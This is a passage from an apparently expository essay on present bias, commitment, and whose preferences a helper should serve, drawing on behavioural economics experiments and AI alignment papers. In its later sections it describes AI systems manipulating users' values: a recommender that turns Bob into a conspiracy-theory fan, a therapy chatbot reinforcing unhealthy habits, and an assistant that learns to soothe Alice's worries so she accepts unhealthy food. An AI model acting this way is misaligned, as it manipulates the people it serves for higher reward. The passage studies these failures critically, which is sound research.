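A discounter who understood the contract's effects would refuse it, because it makes both people worse off. The one with the larger self-control problem, who would pay the penalty half the time, loses more.

Carrera and colleagues estimate that the people who took their contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average, partly because many missed the threshold. They also estimate that participants had an average β of 0.55 but believed it to be 0.84. People with such beliefs know they need help but underestimate how much. This may also explain the results of the field experiment in *When Commitment Fails*, where low-income savers chose their own savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Of those who opened an account, 55% defaulted and lost money, possibly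 because they had set the penalty too low to keep them saving.

Of five other studies that Carrera and colleagues cite, three found that more impatient people wanted commitment more, and two found the opposite. An observer who learns that the office worker agreed to have the chocolate removed should probably become somewhat more confident that the worker is a sophisticated discounter, but should first find out whether the worker would also have agreed to have the fruit removed.

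### Wanting to keep options open

People who expect to know more on Friday than on Monday should want to put off choosing. The person with noisy foresight in the earlier example would give up as much as 1.10 units of utility to postpone the decision. Someone who expects taste shocks has a similar reason to wait. A sophisticated discounter who is sure what Friday will be like would rather decide on Monday.

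Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, ran an experiment with real work over several dates. They recorded what each person planned and then what they did. Reversals and demand for flexibility were both widespread. Neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting could explain the behaviour.

This is some evidence against the view that people switch mainly because of temptation, since people who foresaw being tempted should often have wanted less flexibility. But wanting flexibility shows only that someone expects to learn something useful before the choice, not that they switch because of what they learn. A naive discounter who isn't sure how hungry they will be on Friday would also pay to keep both snacks available, and would then take the chocolate because of present bias.

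### Making people wait before they choose

Suppose the worker sees both snacks at three o'clock on Friday but can't choose until four. A discounter should choose as they would have at three, because the chocolate would be immediate either way. Someone who would have chosen hastily at three may choose differently at four, because they have had an hour to think.

Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, tested this with 122 online workers. Each task was to count the zeros in a large table, which took about a minute. Participants could do 40 tasks in the first of two hour-long work periods, or put some or all of them off until the second. If they put off all 40, they had to do 40, 45, 50 or 60 in the second period, depending on the question. The session lasted equally long whatever they chose, so nobody could leave early by working first.

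The four groups differed in when they saw the options and when they chose:

| Order of events | Average tasks in the first work period |
| --- | --- |
| See the options, choose, work | 30.4 |
| See the options, wait an hour, choose, work | 35.4 |
| See the options, choose, wait an hour, work | 31.6 |
| Wait an hour, see the options, choose, work | 29.1 |

The second group stood out, putting all the work in the first period in 73% of choices, compared with 46% in the first group. Present bias predicts that the third group should have stood out instead, because only they chose while all the work was still an hour away. The fourth group's results show that an hour's delay makes no difference if people don't yet know what they will be choosing between.

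The second group did significantly more early work than the third, whose choices were binding. If the second group were sophisticated discounters who made a plan at the start of the hour and held themselves to it, they should have done no more early work than the third.

The groups were small, but Imas and colleagues repeated the comparison between the first two groups in a laboratory, where they could stop participants from using phones or talking to each other. Among these 72 people, the wait increased early work by 14%, compared with 17% online. Waiting didn't make people more careful in general. Both groups got about two right out of three trick questions that they hadn't seen beforehand.

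The researchers also ran a test at a grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon whose value started at one bag of flour and grew by one bag each day, up to five. Some customers could use the coupon at once, and others had to wait until the next day, when theirs was also worth one bag. In the first group, 25% took the single bag on the first possible day, compared with 9% in the second. Thinking time may not explain all of this difference, because customers who could use the coupon at once were already in the shop, and some may have doubted that the shop would honour it later. Imas and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for trust and for how far people lived from the shop, but they regard the other two experiments as better evidence.

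A wait also gives a mood or a craving time to pass. Imas and colleagues mention research finding that waiting periods for handguns reduce gun homicides by as much as 17%. Some buyers may have reconsidered, while others may have calmed down. Chocolate might arouse a craving that fades within the hour, but counting zeros is unlikely to arouse such a craving for leisure. If the worker takes fruit after a wait, an observer can't tell whether they have thought about it or have stopped craving chocolate without asking how much they still want the chocolate.

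Thinking doesn't always lead people to choose the patient option either. The worker described earlier took chocolate because they had thought about the choice and remembered that dinner would be full of vegetables. So an observer can't rule out poor evaluation just because someone sticks with the chocolate.

### Distraction and time pressure

The reverse test is to make thinking harder. If people have a fixed discount function and apply it correctly, distraction shouldn't affect their choices. Gabaix and Laibson predict that distracted people will seem more impatient, because distraction makes their forecasts less accurate.

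Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, asked people to value delayed payments while adding up red numbers that appeared at random beside the question. A comparison group had nothing to add up, and both groups had 25 seconds for each list of choices. Distraction raised people's doubt about their answers by 5 percentage points. Each extra year of delay reduced the value of a payment by about 5% of its amount in the comparison group and about 3.4% in the distracted group. Distracted people were slightly less patient at the shortest delays, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

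Distracted people discounted long delays less. Enke and Graeber cite earlier experiments by Ebert and Prelec in which time pressure also made people *more* patient when the delays were long enough. Both results fit people paying less attention to the length of the delay. They are harder to explain if distraction weakens self-control instead of judgement, as it might in Peysakhovich's two-system model by making impulses harder to override, because weaker self-control should make people less patient.

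The critic's explanation is harder to dismiss for snacks. If the worker takes chocolate more often on Fridays when they are on the phone, they may be failing to think about Saturday or failing to resist. An observer could learn more by distracting them on some Mondays too. If distraction on Monday makes the worker more likely to order fruit, some of the fruit orders were probably careless.

### Taking advice

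Enke and Graeber's finding that doubtful people are more likely to take advice comes from 153 people who chose between restaurant-delivery vouchers they could use immediately and larger ones they could use one week to two months later. The researchers then told them, truthfully, that a few academic economists recommended always taking the later voucher, though the choice depended on a person's own preferences, and let them revise their choices. 34% of participants did so, nearly always towards the later voucher. People who had expressed doubt about their first answer were 16 percentage points more likely to revise than those who had expressed none.

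Some people may have revised their choices to please the researchers. That would explain the gap only if doubtful people are also more eager to please, which is possible. Advice can also lead people away from what they want. The economists didn't know anyone's circumstances, so a participant who gave up tonight's dinner for a larger voucher in two months may have been wrong to trust them.

Information can have similar effects outside the laboratory. Gabaix and Laibson describe a programme that told older American workers about the benefits of claiming Social Security later. A year on, early retirement was 4 percentage points lower. Discounting alone wouldn't predict this, but it is unclear whether the workers learned new facts or thought properly about facts they already knew.

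### Work instead of money

O'Donoghue and Rabin's objection to using money and the results from the atemporal mirrors are both reasons to measure present bias with something else. Researchers have turned to tedious work, which people can't borrow or save. If present bias applies to what people experience, it should be clearer in choices about work than in choices about money.

The estimates fit this. Imas and colleagues estimate β at 0.91 for counting zeros, and they cite 0.90 from an earlier work experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger. The Danish adults who chose between sums of money had an average β between 0.99 and 1.00. The gym estimate of 0.55 is much lower, but it comes from people who may have joined partly because they found exercise difficult.

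Work also causes problems, because most participants in the online experiment wanted to get it over with. Even when delaying tasks didn't increase their number, participants did about 28 of the 40 in the first period. When they could choose between 40 tasks in the first period and 35 in the second, 45% chose the 40. Neither exponential discounting nor present bias can explain this, since both give people a reason to put off unpleasant work.

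Imas and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing groups who made the same choices at different times. Their estimate of β reflects the difference between the first and third rows of the table above, which is only 1.25 tasks and not statistically significant on its own. β is significantly below 1 only in a model with further assumptions about fatigue and effort. The estimate from Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger is similarly fragile, because Strack and Taubinsky found that a wide range of values is consistent with that experiment.

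Imas and colleagues also use their model to estimate that, when people had no time to think, neglect reduced the weight they gave to later work by about 16%, compared with about 9% for present bias. Both effects can occur in the same person, so an observer doesn't always have to choose between the two explanations.

### Whether the old plan returns

The simplest test may be to see what the worker orders the next Monday. Another fruit order counts against a lasting change of values but does little to separate the other explanations.

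In the lecture slides *Time Preferences*, Dean (2022) applies the earlier argument about lopsided switching to an experiment with thirsty people. 60% preferred juice now to twice as much in five minutes, but only 30% preferred the smaller amount when both options were delayed by another twenty minutes. Dean notes that Strack and Taubinsky's work complicates the argument, so an observer would also want to know whether people go back to their original ranking.

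An experiment can easily leave out a later choice about the future. Halevy's three choices, for example, show whether students kept to their plan when the month ended, but not what they would then have planned for the month after. A fourth choice about that later month would have helped to distinguish a student who was tempted by immediate money from one who had become less patient in general.

Longer records would help, because Gabaix and Laibson predict that people who misjudge the future will look more patient as they gain experience with a particular kind of choice. If the worker switches less often over ten weeks, poor evaluation seems a good explanation, but if they still order fruit and take chocolate in the tenth week, present bias is more plausible. Fewer switches wouldn't be conclusive, because a naive discounter can also learn from experience, become sophisticated and start asking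 colleagues to hide the chocolate.

The next order can also mislead. The worker may tick the fruit box out of habit or because colleagues will see the form. A worker who has learned that the apples are mealy will order chocolate even though their values haven't changed.

### A worked comparison

An observer might use Bayes' rule to combine several of these observations. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The calculation assumes that the observations are independent, meaning that once we know the cause of the switch, one observation doesn't help us predict the others.

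The observer considers three explanations and starts by treating them as equally likely. The worker may be present-biased, may have made a hasty choice on Friday after a careful order on Monday, or may have had a lasting change of values. The observer then sees four things:

1. The worker orders fruit on Monday and takes chocolate on Friday.
2. On Monday, the worker had declined a free offer to have the chocolate removed.
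3. On Friday, the observer asks the worker to think for ten minutes and choose again, and the worker takes fruit.
4. The next Monday, the worker orders fruit.

The middle columns give the probability of each observation under each explanation. The last column gives the updated probabilities of the three explanations, in the same order:

| Observation | Present bias | Hasty choice | Changed values | Updated probabilities |
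| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switches to chocolate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 |
| Declines free commitment | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.36, 0.43, 0.21 |
| Returns to fruit after reflection | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.18, 0.76, 0.05 |
| Orders fruit next week | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.21, 0.78, 0.01 |

Each row starts from the updated probabilities in the row above. Present bias is the best explanation after the switch alone, but after all four observations a hasty choice is nearly four times as likely as present bias.

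Most of this comes from the third row, the worker's return to fruit, which is 3.5 times as likely after a hasty choice as under present bias. Without that observation, the final probabilities would be 0.47, 0.50 and 0.03, and the observer could hardly distinguish present bias from a hasty choice. If the worker had kept the chocolate after thinking about it, the probabilities would be 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05, in favour of present bias.

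The observer should therefore consider whether 0.2 and 0.7 are reasonable. Together with the first row, they imply that about 35% of people who switch would go back to fruit after reflection. This is a little lower than the experiments suggest. In the online work experiment, people put off at least some of the work in 54% of choices without a wait and half as many, 27%, with one. But these figures combine people who switched for different reasons, so they don't show how often present-biased people change their minds when asked to think. If ten minutes also lets a craving fade, a present-biased worker might return to fruit half the time. Using 0.5 instead of 0.2 lowers the probability that the choice was hasty from 0.78 to 0.60.

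The commitment offer matters less, and the gym experiment suggests that an observer could easily read too much into an acceptance. On the table's figures, only 10% of people who choose hastily or whose values later change would accept the offer, so if the worker had accepted, the final probability of present bias would be 0.70. But about 30% of gym members accepted contracts that probably did nothing for them. If 30% of the hasty choosers and of those whose values change would accept any offer, the probability of present bias falls to 0.44.

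The observations may not be independent either. A worker who thinks the observer approves of fruit might choose it for that reason both after reflection and in the next week's order. The observer would then count one motive as two separate pieces of evidence. This would hardly affect the comparison between present bias and a hasty choice, because next week's order is about equally likely under both. But the observer would have ruled out a change of values too quickly.

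The result also depends on when the worker was hasty. They may have ticked the fruit box on Monday without thinking, then considered Friday's choice properly. In that case, thinking again on Friday should lead them to choose chocolate again. The observer can add this hasty plan as a fourth explanation and give all four equal starting odds. Assume each observation is as likely under a hasty plan as under a hasty choice, except that the worker has only a 0.1 chance of returning to fruit after reflection. With the observations in the table, the final probabilities are then 0.19 for present bias, 0.70 for a hasty choice, 0.10 for a hasty plan and 0.01 for changed values.

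If the worker had instead kept the chocolate after reflection, a hasty plan would have become the most likely explanation, at 0.45, with present bias at 0.37. More thinking on Friday would not separate these two explanations, since the worker would choose chocolate under both. The observer could learn more by asking the worker to think for ten minutes on Monday, before ordering. A present-biased worker would still order fruit, while one who would otherwise have planned hastily would probably order chocolate.

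## Which of the conflicting choices counts as intended

Suppose the observer knows that the worker orders fruit every Monday and takes chocolate every Friday because of present bias, and that further tests would reveal nothing new. A helper who can offer only one snack still has to decide which ranking to follow.

That depends on the worker's intended values, meaning the values a helper should treat as what the worker is trying to achieve. The snack is an easy case because little depends on it and the worker returns to the same plan each week. In a harder case, a lawyer expecting a first child accepts a demanding job abroad that starts a year after the birth, and asks a friend not to let them back out. The lawyer knows the hours and knows that many new parents come to want more time at home. When the year is up, the lawyer turns the job down because time with the child now matters more to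 them than the work. They aren't just tired, and they still feel the same ten years later.

### Trusting the view from a distance

O'Donoghue and Rabin propose judging welfare with β set to 1, which favours the fruit. On Monday the worker compares Friday with Saturday without giving either day extra weight for being today. The Friday ranking is also outnumbered, because the worker would have ordered fruit on every earlier day and will wish on Saturday, when the taste has gone and the benefit arrives, that they had eaten it.

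Two-system models reach a similar answer by assuming that the deliberate system's rewards are the person's true ones. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* counts this as an advantage over hyperbolic models, in which an observer must decide which day's self to care about before asking whether an intervention helped. But the advantage depends on that assumption, and an observer who doubts that Monday's self should overrule Friday's could doubt the assumption too.

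One argument for the chocolate is that people choosing in advance can overlook pleasures as well as temptations. The Monday worker isn't the one who will sit at the table on Friday afternoon, and may care too little about what that is like. The value of β doesn't resolve this. A β of 0.5 means that the present counts twice as much relative to the future as it would without the bias, but that could be because the worker cares too much about now or too little about later.

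The best reply is to ask the worker, while they are eating the chocolate, what they want *next* Friday. They order fruit. If they thought the pleasure of eating chocolate deserved more weight, they would order chocolate for next week too. They give that pleasure more weight only today, and they would probably struggle to say why today is special, which seems a good reason to bring the fruit.

It is harder to say how patient the long-run view is. A beta-delta discounter with β set to 1 still discounts by δ each day, but a hyperbolic discounter's daily discount rate falls toward zero as the options move further into the future. With k = 1, a hyperbolic discounter would wait an extra day for $101 instead of $100 if both payments were more than 99 days away, and for a single extra cent if the payments were far enough away. Two observers who both trust the long-run view could therefore give different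 advice if they fitted different curves.

The advance ranking deserves special trust only when a person switched because an outcome came closer. In the lawyer's case, it favours the job, so the friend would have to push the lawyer, now a parent, to leave home for work they no longer care about. The arguments for the fruit don't apply here, because the lawyer's later selves all agree with one another and would also refuse a similar job starting in five years.

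### What the person would choose with full information

Many people would say someone's intended values are those they would act on if they knew all the facts and had thought them through. This definition works well for the worker who didn't know the apples were mealy and for the one who chose hastily.

Gabaix and Laibson rely on this standard when they say that as-if discounting has no bearing on what is good for a person. In their model, the impatience would vanish with perfect foresight, so it is a gap between what people choose and what they truly prefer. They conclude that it is desirable to help people forecast better and so act more patiently. This conclusion follows only if poor foresight causes the impatience. A present-biased worker who knew everything about both snacks would still order fruit on Monday and take chocolate on Friday, so the helper would still have to decide which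 day's choice to follow.

Some versions of the standard avoid this problem by adding a condition. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The first three conditions concern what the person knows and how well they think, but complete self-control already assumes that the Friday worker should have resisted, which is the first view.

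The lawyer's case raises a different difficulty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats informed preferences as only a partial answer to changing preferences. People's values can also drift, or change because they choose to live differently. The later values are then no better informed or more rational than the earlier ones, so asking what the person would want if informed gives one answer before the change and another after it.

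One could reply that the lawyer did learn what it is like to love this particular child, which nobody could have told them in advance, and that this would make the later ranking the informed one. But the lawyer may also have lost a vivid sense of why the work used to matter. To be fully informed, they would have to appreciate both lives at once, and it is unclear whether anyone can.

In a more modest version of this view, the helper corrects particular errors and leaves the rest to the person. It mentions the mealy apples, or gives the worker an hour to think, and then brings whatever they ask for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could go further and infer what someone would want after more thought, using models of people who plan with limited effort, such as those in the gem mazes. This would work best where people agree about what counts as an error.

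### Rankings that no choice contradicts

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose ranking x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. This criterion avoids choosing between the selves. Under weak assumptions, its rankings contain no cycles, and no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

For the beta-delta worker, whether the criterion ranks fruit against chocolate depends on how much benefit the fruit brings the next day. With β = 0.5, the worker's choices conflict when this benefit is between 183 and 267, so the criterion gives no ranking in that range. With β = 0.9, the bias is weaker and the range shrinks to between 183 and 193, so the criterion can rank the two snacks in more cases.

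It can also identify some losses without deciding which of the conflicting choices counts as intended. Take the naive borrower who puts off a $10 library fine and ends up paying $25. If offered only those two options at the start, they would have paid the $10. The $10 option is gone by the following week, so they never choose paying $25 over paying $10, and an observer can say that procrastination made them worse off. The same reasoning applies to someone who buys a gym membership and never uses it.

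However, the criterion gives no ranking when choices conflict, as the present-biased worker's and the lawyer's do, and these are the cases where a helper most needs one. The lawyer's old choice would block a ranking for the rest of their life, no matter how often they later chose to stay at home. Random slips would also block a ranking. Someone who prefers fruit strongly enough to take it 95% of the time still takes chocolate occasionally, so the criterion, read literally, wouldn't rank the two.

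Results also depend on which choices the observer counts. If the observer looks only at moments when a smoker has a cigarette to hand, and the smoker always lights it, the observer will infer that the smoker prefers smoking to not smoking. To avoid this, the observer must also count choices the smoker makes in advance, such as paying for a course that would stop them smoking next month.

Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion can't rank everything, and say that principled refinements can extend it. An observer might discard the fruit order of someone who didn't know that the apples were mealy, leaving only choices of chocolate. But the observer must then judge which choices were mistakes. Bernheim, in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, defends starting from choices because the alternatives may need assumptions about people's underlying objectives that nobody can verify. Armstrong and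 Mindermann's result makes the need for such assumptions a serious concern. A helper who has no ranking might do better to admit it and look for an option that both selves prefer, such as a fruit the worker finds as tempting as chocolate.

### Whether there is a preference underneath

On the first two views, some choices are mistakes, and the task is to work out what the person would have chosen if they had made no mistake. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent with true preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that causes the errors. But economists who take this approach offer no psychological account of the inner agent and assume that it is rational.

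In one experiment, students put a value on a coffee mug. Some chose between the mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Others first received the mug as a gift and then said whether they would sell it at each of the same prices. Their median was $7.12. Both groups faced the same options, since everyone would leave with either the mug or the money. The way the choice is presented seems a poor reason to value a mug at more than twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

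They make the same point about the Amsterdam snacks. People asked for more unhealthy snacks if they ordered late in the afternoon, even for delivery at the same time the following week. The time of ordering is no reason to eat something different a week later, so the orders seem inconsistent. But that doesn't show that the apple is correct and the Mars bar a mistake, or the reverse.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If a customer buys the more expensive of two identical electricity supplies because the tariffs are confusing, we can safely assume that the customer would rather pay less. We can rank the supplies by price without relying on the customer's judgement, but we have no such ranking for snacks. They also compare a planner who steers adults towards better choices with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right, but the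 child isn't mistaken about wanting chocolate, and calling an adult's choice a mistake makes paternalism look like help.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, separates Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's critique into three claims and questions each of them. The claims are that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of trying to satisfy such preferences. Someone could accept the second claim and reject the first, because there may be a fact about what the worker would want without their errors that is very hard to find out. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

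*The Econ within or the Econ above* also defends purification, but without assuming an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On this account, purified preferences are the ones that would make the person's attitudes coherent, even if nothing inside the person has worked them out.

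This answers the complaint about psychology, but coherence alone doesn't determine which snack counts as intended. Ordering and eating fruit is as coherent as ordering and eating chocolate. To choose between them, an observer has to look at the worker's other attitudes. Perhaps the worker has told friends that they want to eat better, feels annoyed every Friday evening, and has never regretted eating an apple. Most of the evidence then favours fruit. Another worker might regret nothing and order fruit only because it looks good on the form. If a worker's attitudes are evenly balanced, Infante and colleagues may be right that there is no answer.

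The lawyer also fits their view well. It would be strange to insist that one hidden preference about the job explained both the acceptance and the refusal. But the friend still has to act, and learning that the lawyer has no single preference doesn't tell them what to do.

### When the values themselves have changed

If the lawyer's new values aren't errors, the obvious answer is to serve them because they are the lawyer's values now. A helper who accepts this doesn't have to bring the present-biased worker chocolate, because the worker's next fruit order suggests that their values didn't change between Monday and Friday.

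Serving current values gives less help when a choice determines what the person's values will be. Go back to before the pregnancy, when the lawyer is deciding whether to have a child at all. Suppose they would rate the two lives like this:

| | By their present values | By the values they would have as a parent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have a child | 4 | 12 |
| Don't have a child | 10 | 3 |

By their present values, they shouldn't have a child. But if they judge each life by the values they would have while living it, having a child scores 12 and not having one scores 10. They will probably be glad of whichever choice they make, so that doesn't help them decide.

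Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss treating a person as a series of selves at different times and combining their preferences. They refer to the philosophers L. A. Paul and Richard Pettigrew on the difficult question of how much weight each self should get. In the example, let w be the weight on the lawyer's present values and 1 − w the weight on the values they would have later. Having a child then scores 4w + 12(1 − w), and not having one scores 10 whatever the weight, so the lawyer should have a child if w is below 0.25.

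That threshold makes sense only if the two columns can be compared. Doubling both numbers in the last column wouldn't change any choice a parent would make, but it would raise the threshold to 0.7. Ambiguity in the scale of a person's utilities is harmless when they have only one set of values, but here the scale can decide the answer, and neither self's choices reveal it.

A person also may not be like a committee at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the approach ignores the practical unity that makes someone a single person rather than a collection of moments. The lawyer accepted the job expecting to carry out the decision, and may think that a promise to themselves should count for something even after they have changed.

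Not every change of values should count, because some changes are bad for the people who undergo them. Some people adapt to oppressive conditions and stop wanting what they can't have, and others become addicted. A tobacco company shouldn't be able to make smoking good for someone by creating the craving for it. Someone who thinks changes of values should count can reply that only legitimate ones do, and that the lawyer's is legitimate because nobody engineered it. This seems right about the lawyer, but it requires a general account of which changes are legitimate, which philosophers and AI researchers are still debating.

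### What a platform can learn from longer sessions

These disagreements matter in practice for systems that act on inferred preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues take the first view and treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's own. Even a platform that accepts this view can easily misjudge whether it is helping.

In their model, each item costs the user W in lost time and is worth v on average for as long as the forward-looking part stays interested. After each item, its interest continues with probability q. The impulsive part makes the user move straight on to another item with probability p, whether or not the forward-looking part has had enough. The expected session length and the user's expected gain are

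length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The second term in each formula covers the items that the user views after losing interest. These items lengthen the session but take up the user's time without any benefit. If the forward-looking part foresees a negative gain, the user stays away from the platform altogether.

Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8. The table shows what happens as the platform chooses content with a stronger pull on the impulsive part. In the last column, such content is also somewhat more valuable, so that v = 2 + 0.8p:

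| p | Items per session | Gain if only the pull rises | Gain if value rises too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | None | User quits | User quits |

A platform can't tell from session length whether users are better off. In the third column, sessions grow from 5 items to 8, but users lose more than half of their gain. If the platform had instead kept p at 0 and raised q to 0.875 by offering content that stayed interesting for longer, sessions would also have grown to 8 items, but the gain would have risen to 8. In the first case, the platform may see no clear sign of trouble until a heavy user deletes their account.

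The last column shows why a platform shouldn't avoid everything tempting. Up to a point, users in that column benefit from the stronger pull because better content comes with it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use data other than engagement, even in small amounts, to learn which kind of content they have. They also point out that features such as autoplay should do more harm with some kinds of content than with others. A browser extension that re-ranked posts purely for the user's benefit would face the same problem if it had only engagement data.

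Anyone who rejects the first view will question the gain columns. If Infante and colleagues are right, for some users there may be no fact about whether the last three items were a waste. Still, a user who installs an app to block the site has given some evidence about this that a platform could use.

### Systems that can change what people want

The platform in this model doesn't change its users' values, but real systems might, which makes the choice between earlier and later selves more serious. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function can change from step to step, partly because of the system's actions. They then ask which of these reward functions should be used to score those actions.

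Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who would rather not see conspiracy theories but would come to love them if he did. Each one shown to him scores −100 by his original values and 100 by the values he would acquire. Suppose a system scores every step by the values Bob has at the time. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, the second brings the total back to zero, and the third makes it positive. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore change Bob's values. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective.

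They compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Whose values score the system's actions | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The person's at each step | It pays to make the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | The same, even within a single step |
| The person's at the start | The system resists later changes of mind |
| Those they would have had without the system | The system gives up on helping them improve on those values |
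| The person's at each step, with a ban on influencing them | The system may be able to do very little |
| The person's at each step, looking only one step ahead | The system is less capable and may still use clickbait |
| One set chosen in advance | Somebody has to know which set is right |
| Every set they could have, all of which must accept the result over inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

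Several of these objectives correspond to the views above. Scoring by the person's starting values resembles trusting the advance view. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient wants at the outset, including some unhealthy habits of thought, and keeps encouraging those habits after the patient would have begun to question them. Scoring by one set of values chosen in advance covers attempts to serve what people would want after correcting their biases. The final objective is similar to Bernheim and Rangel's criterion and has the same weakness. Under this objective, a helper with one snack to bring could not help the present-biased worker, though better apples might be acceptable to both of the worker's selves.

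A system can harm someone by fully respecting the values they started with. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that kept judging outcomes by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Most people would say the system wrongs Bob. But if it had introduced him to jazz, which he disliked at first and then loved, many people would call that a good recommendation, even though the numbers could be exactly the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical description sometimes can't determine which objective is right, even when the observer knows all of a person's reward functions and how they change. Someone has to judge whether the change was good or fair.

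*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered, with some concerning the moment and others longer-term commitments, and as partly formed through interaction with the system. If so, we would expect high satisfaction both from a system that respects its users and from one that has led them to want what it offers.

### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They propose aiming instead for the standards people would expect of someone in that role. They suggest that a good assistant stays uncertain about what a person wants and doesn't assume that a preference in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It puts their values ahead of a passing request, but leaves room for those values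 to change and doesn't manipulate them.

They point out that developers already do something like this. People who compare a language model's answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would personally like to receive it. Their judgements are evidence about a standard for good answers, even though developers usually call them preferences.

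The law has long used role-based standards. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) describe fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, who must act with loyalty and care towards people who can't specify everything they want in a contract. Trustees, for example, must manage money according to accepted principles of sound investment, so they don't have to work out each beneficiary's exact attitude to risk. Benthall and Shekman explain how designers could apply similar duties to AI systems. A duty of loyalty would forbid a shopping assistant from steering users towards its owner's products. It would help less in deciding whether the lawyer should take the job, because there is no accepted standard for how much a parent should work.

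A critic could say that appealing to a good assistant only restates the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. A good assistant respects both her values and her freedom to change them, and here the two seem to conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a complete answer, and think that society will have to agree on one.

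The standard still gives the assistant some guidance. The assistant shouldn't soothe Alice's worries about her health until she is happy to eat badly, as one version of it learns to do in training. It can ask why she has changed her mind. If her doctor has told her that the diet is unnecessary, the old instruction no longer serves its purpose. If she has had a bad day, the assistant can remind her what she asked for and suggest waiting an hour. If she has thought about it for months and would now rather enjoy her food than live longer, her situation is more like the lawyer's, and continuing to refuse would be hard to justify.

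The assistant could also have asked Alice at the start what should count as a reason to lift the ban. Her first request was partly about food and partly about which of her future requests to obey. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their formalism can't directly express preferences about which requests to obey. An assistant that knew these preferences would have to guess less about which self to serve. It would still face a difficulty if Alice later rejected the conditions she had set for lifting the ban, and people are unlikely to foresee every change that would give them a good reason to do so.
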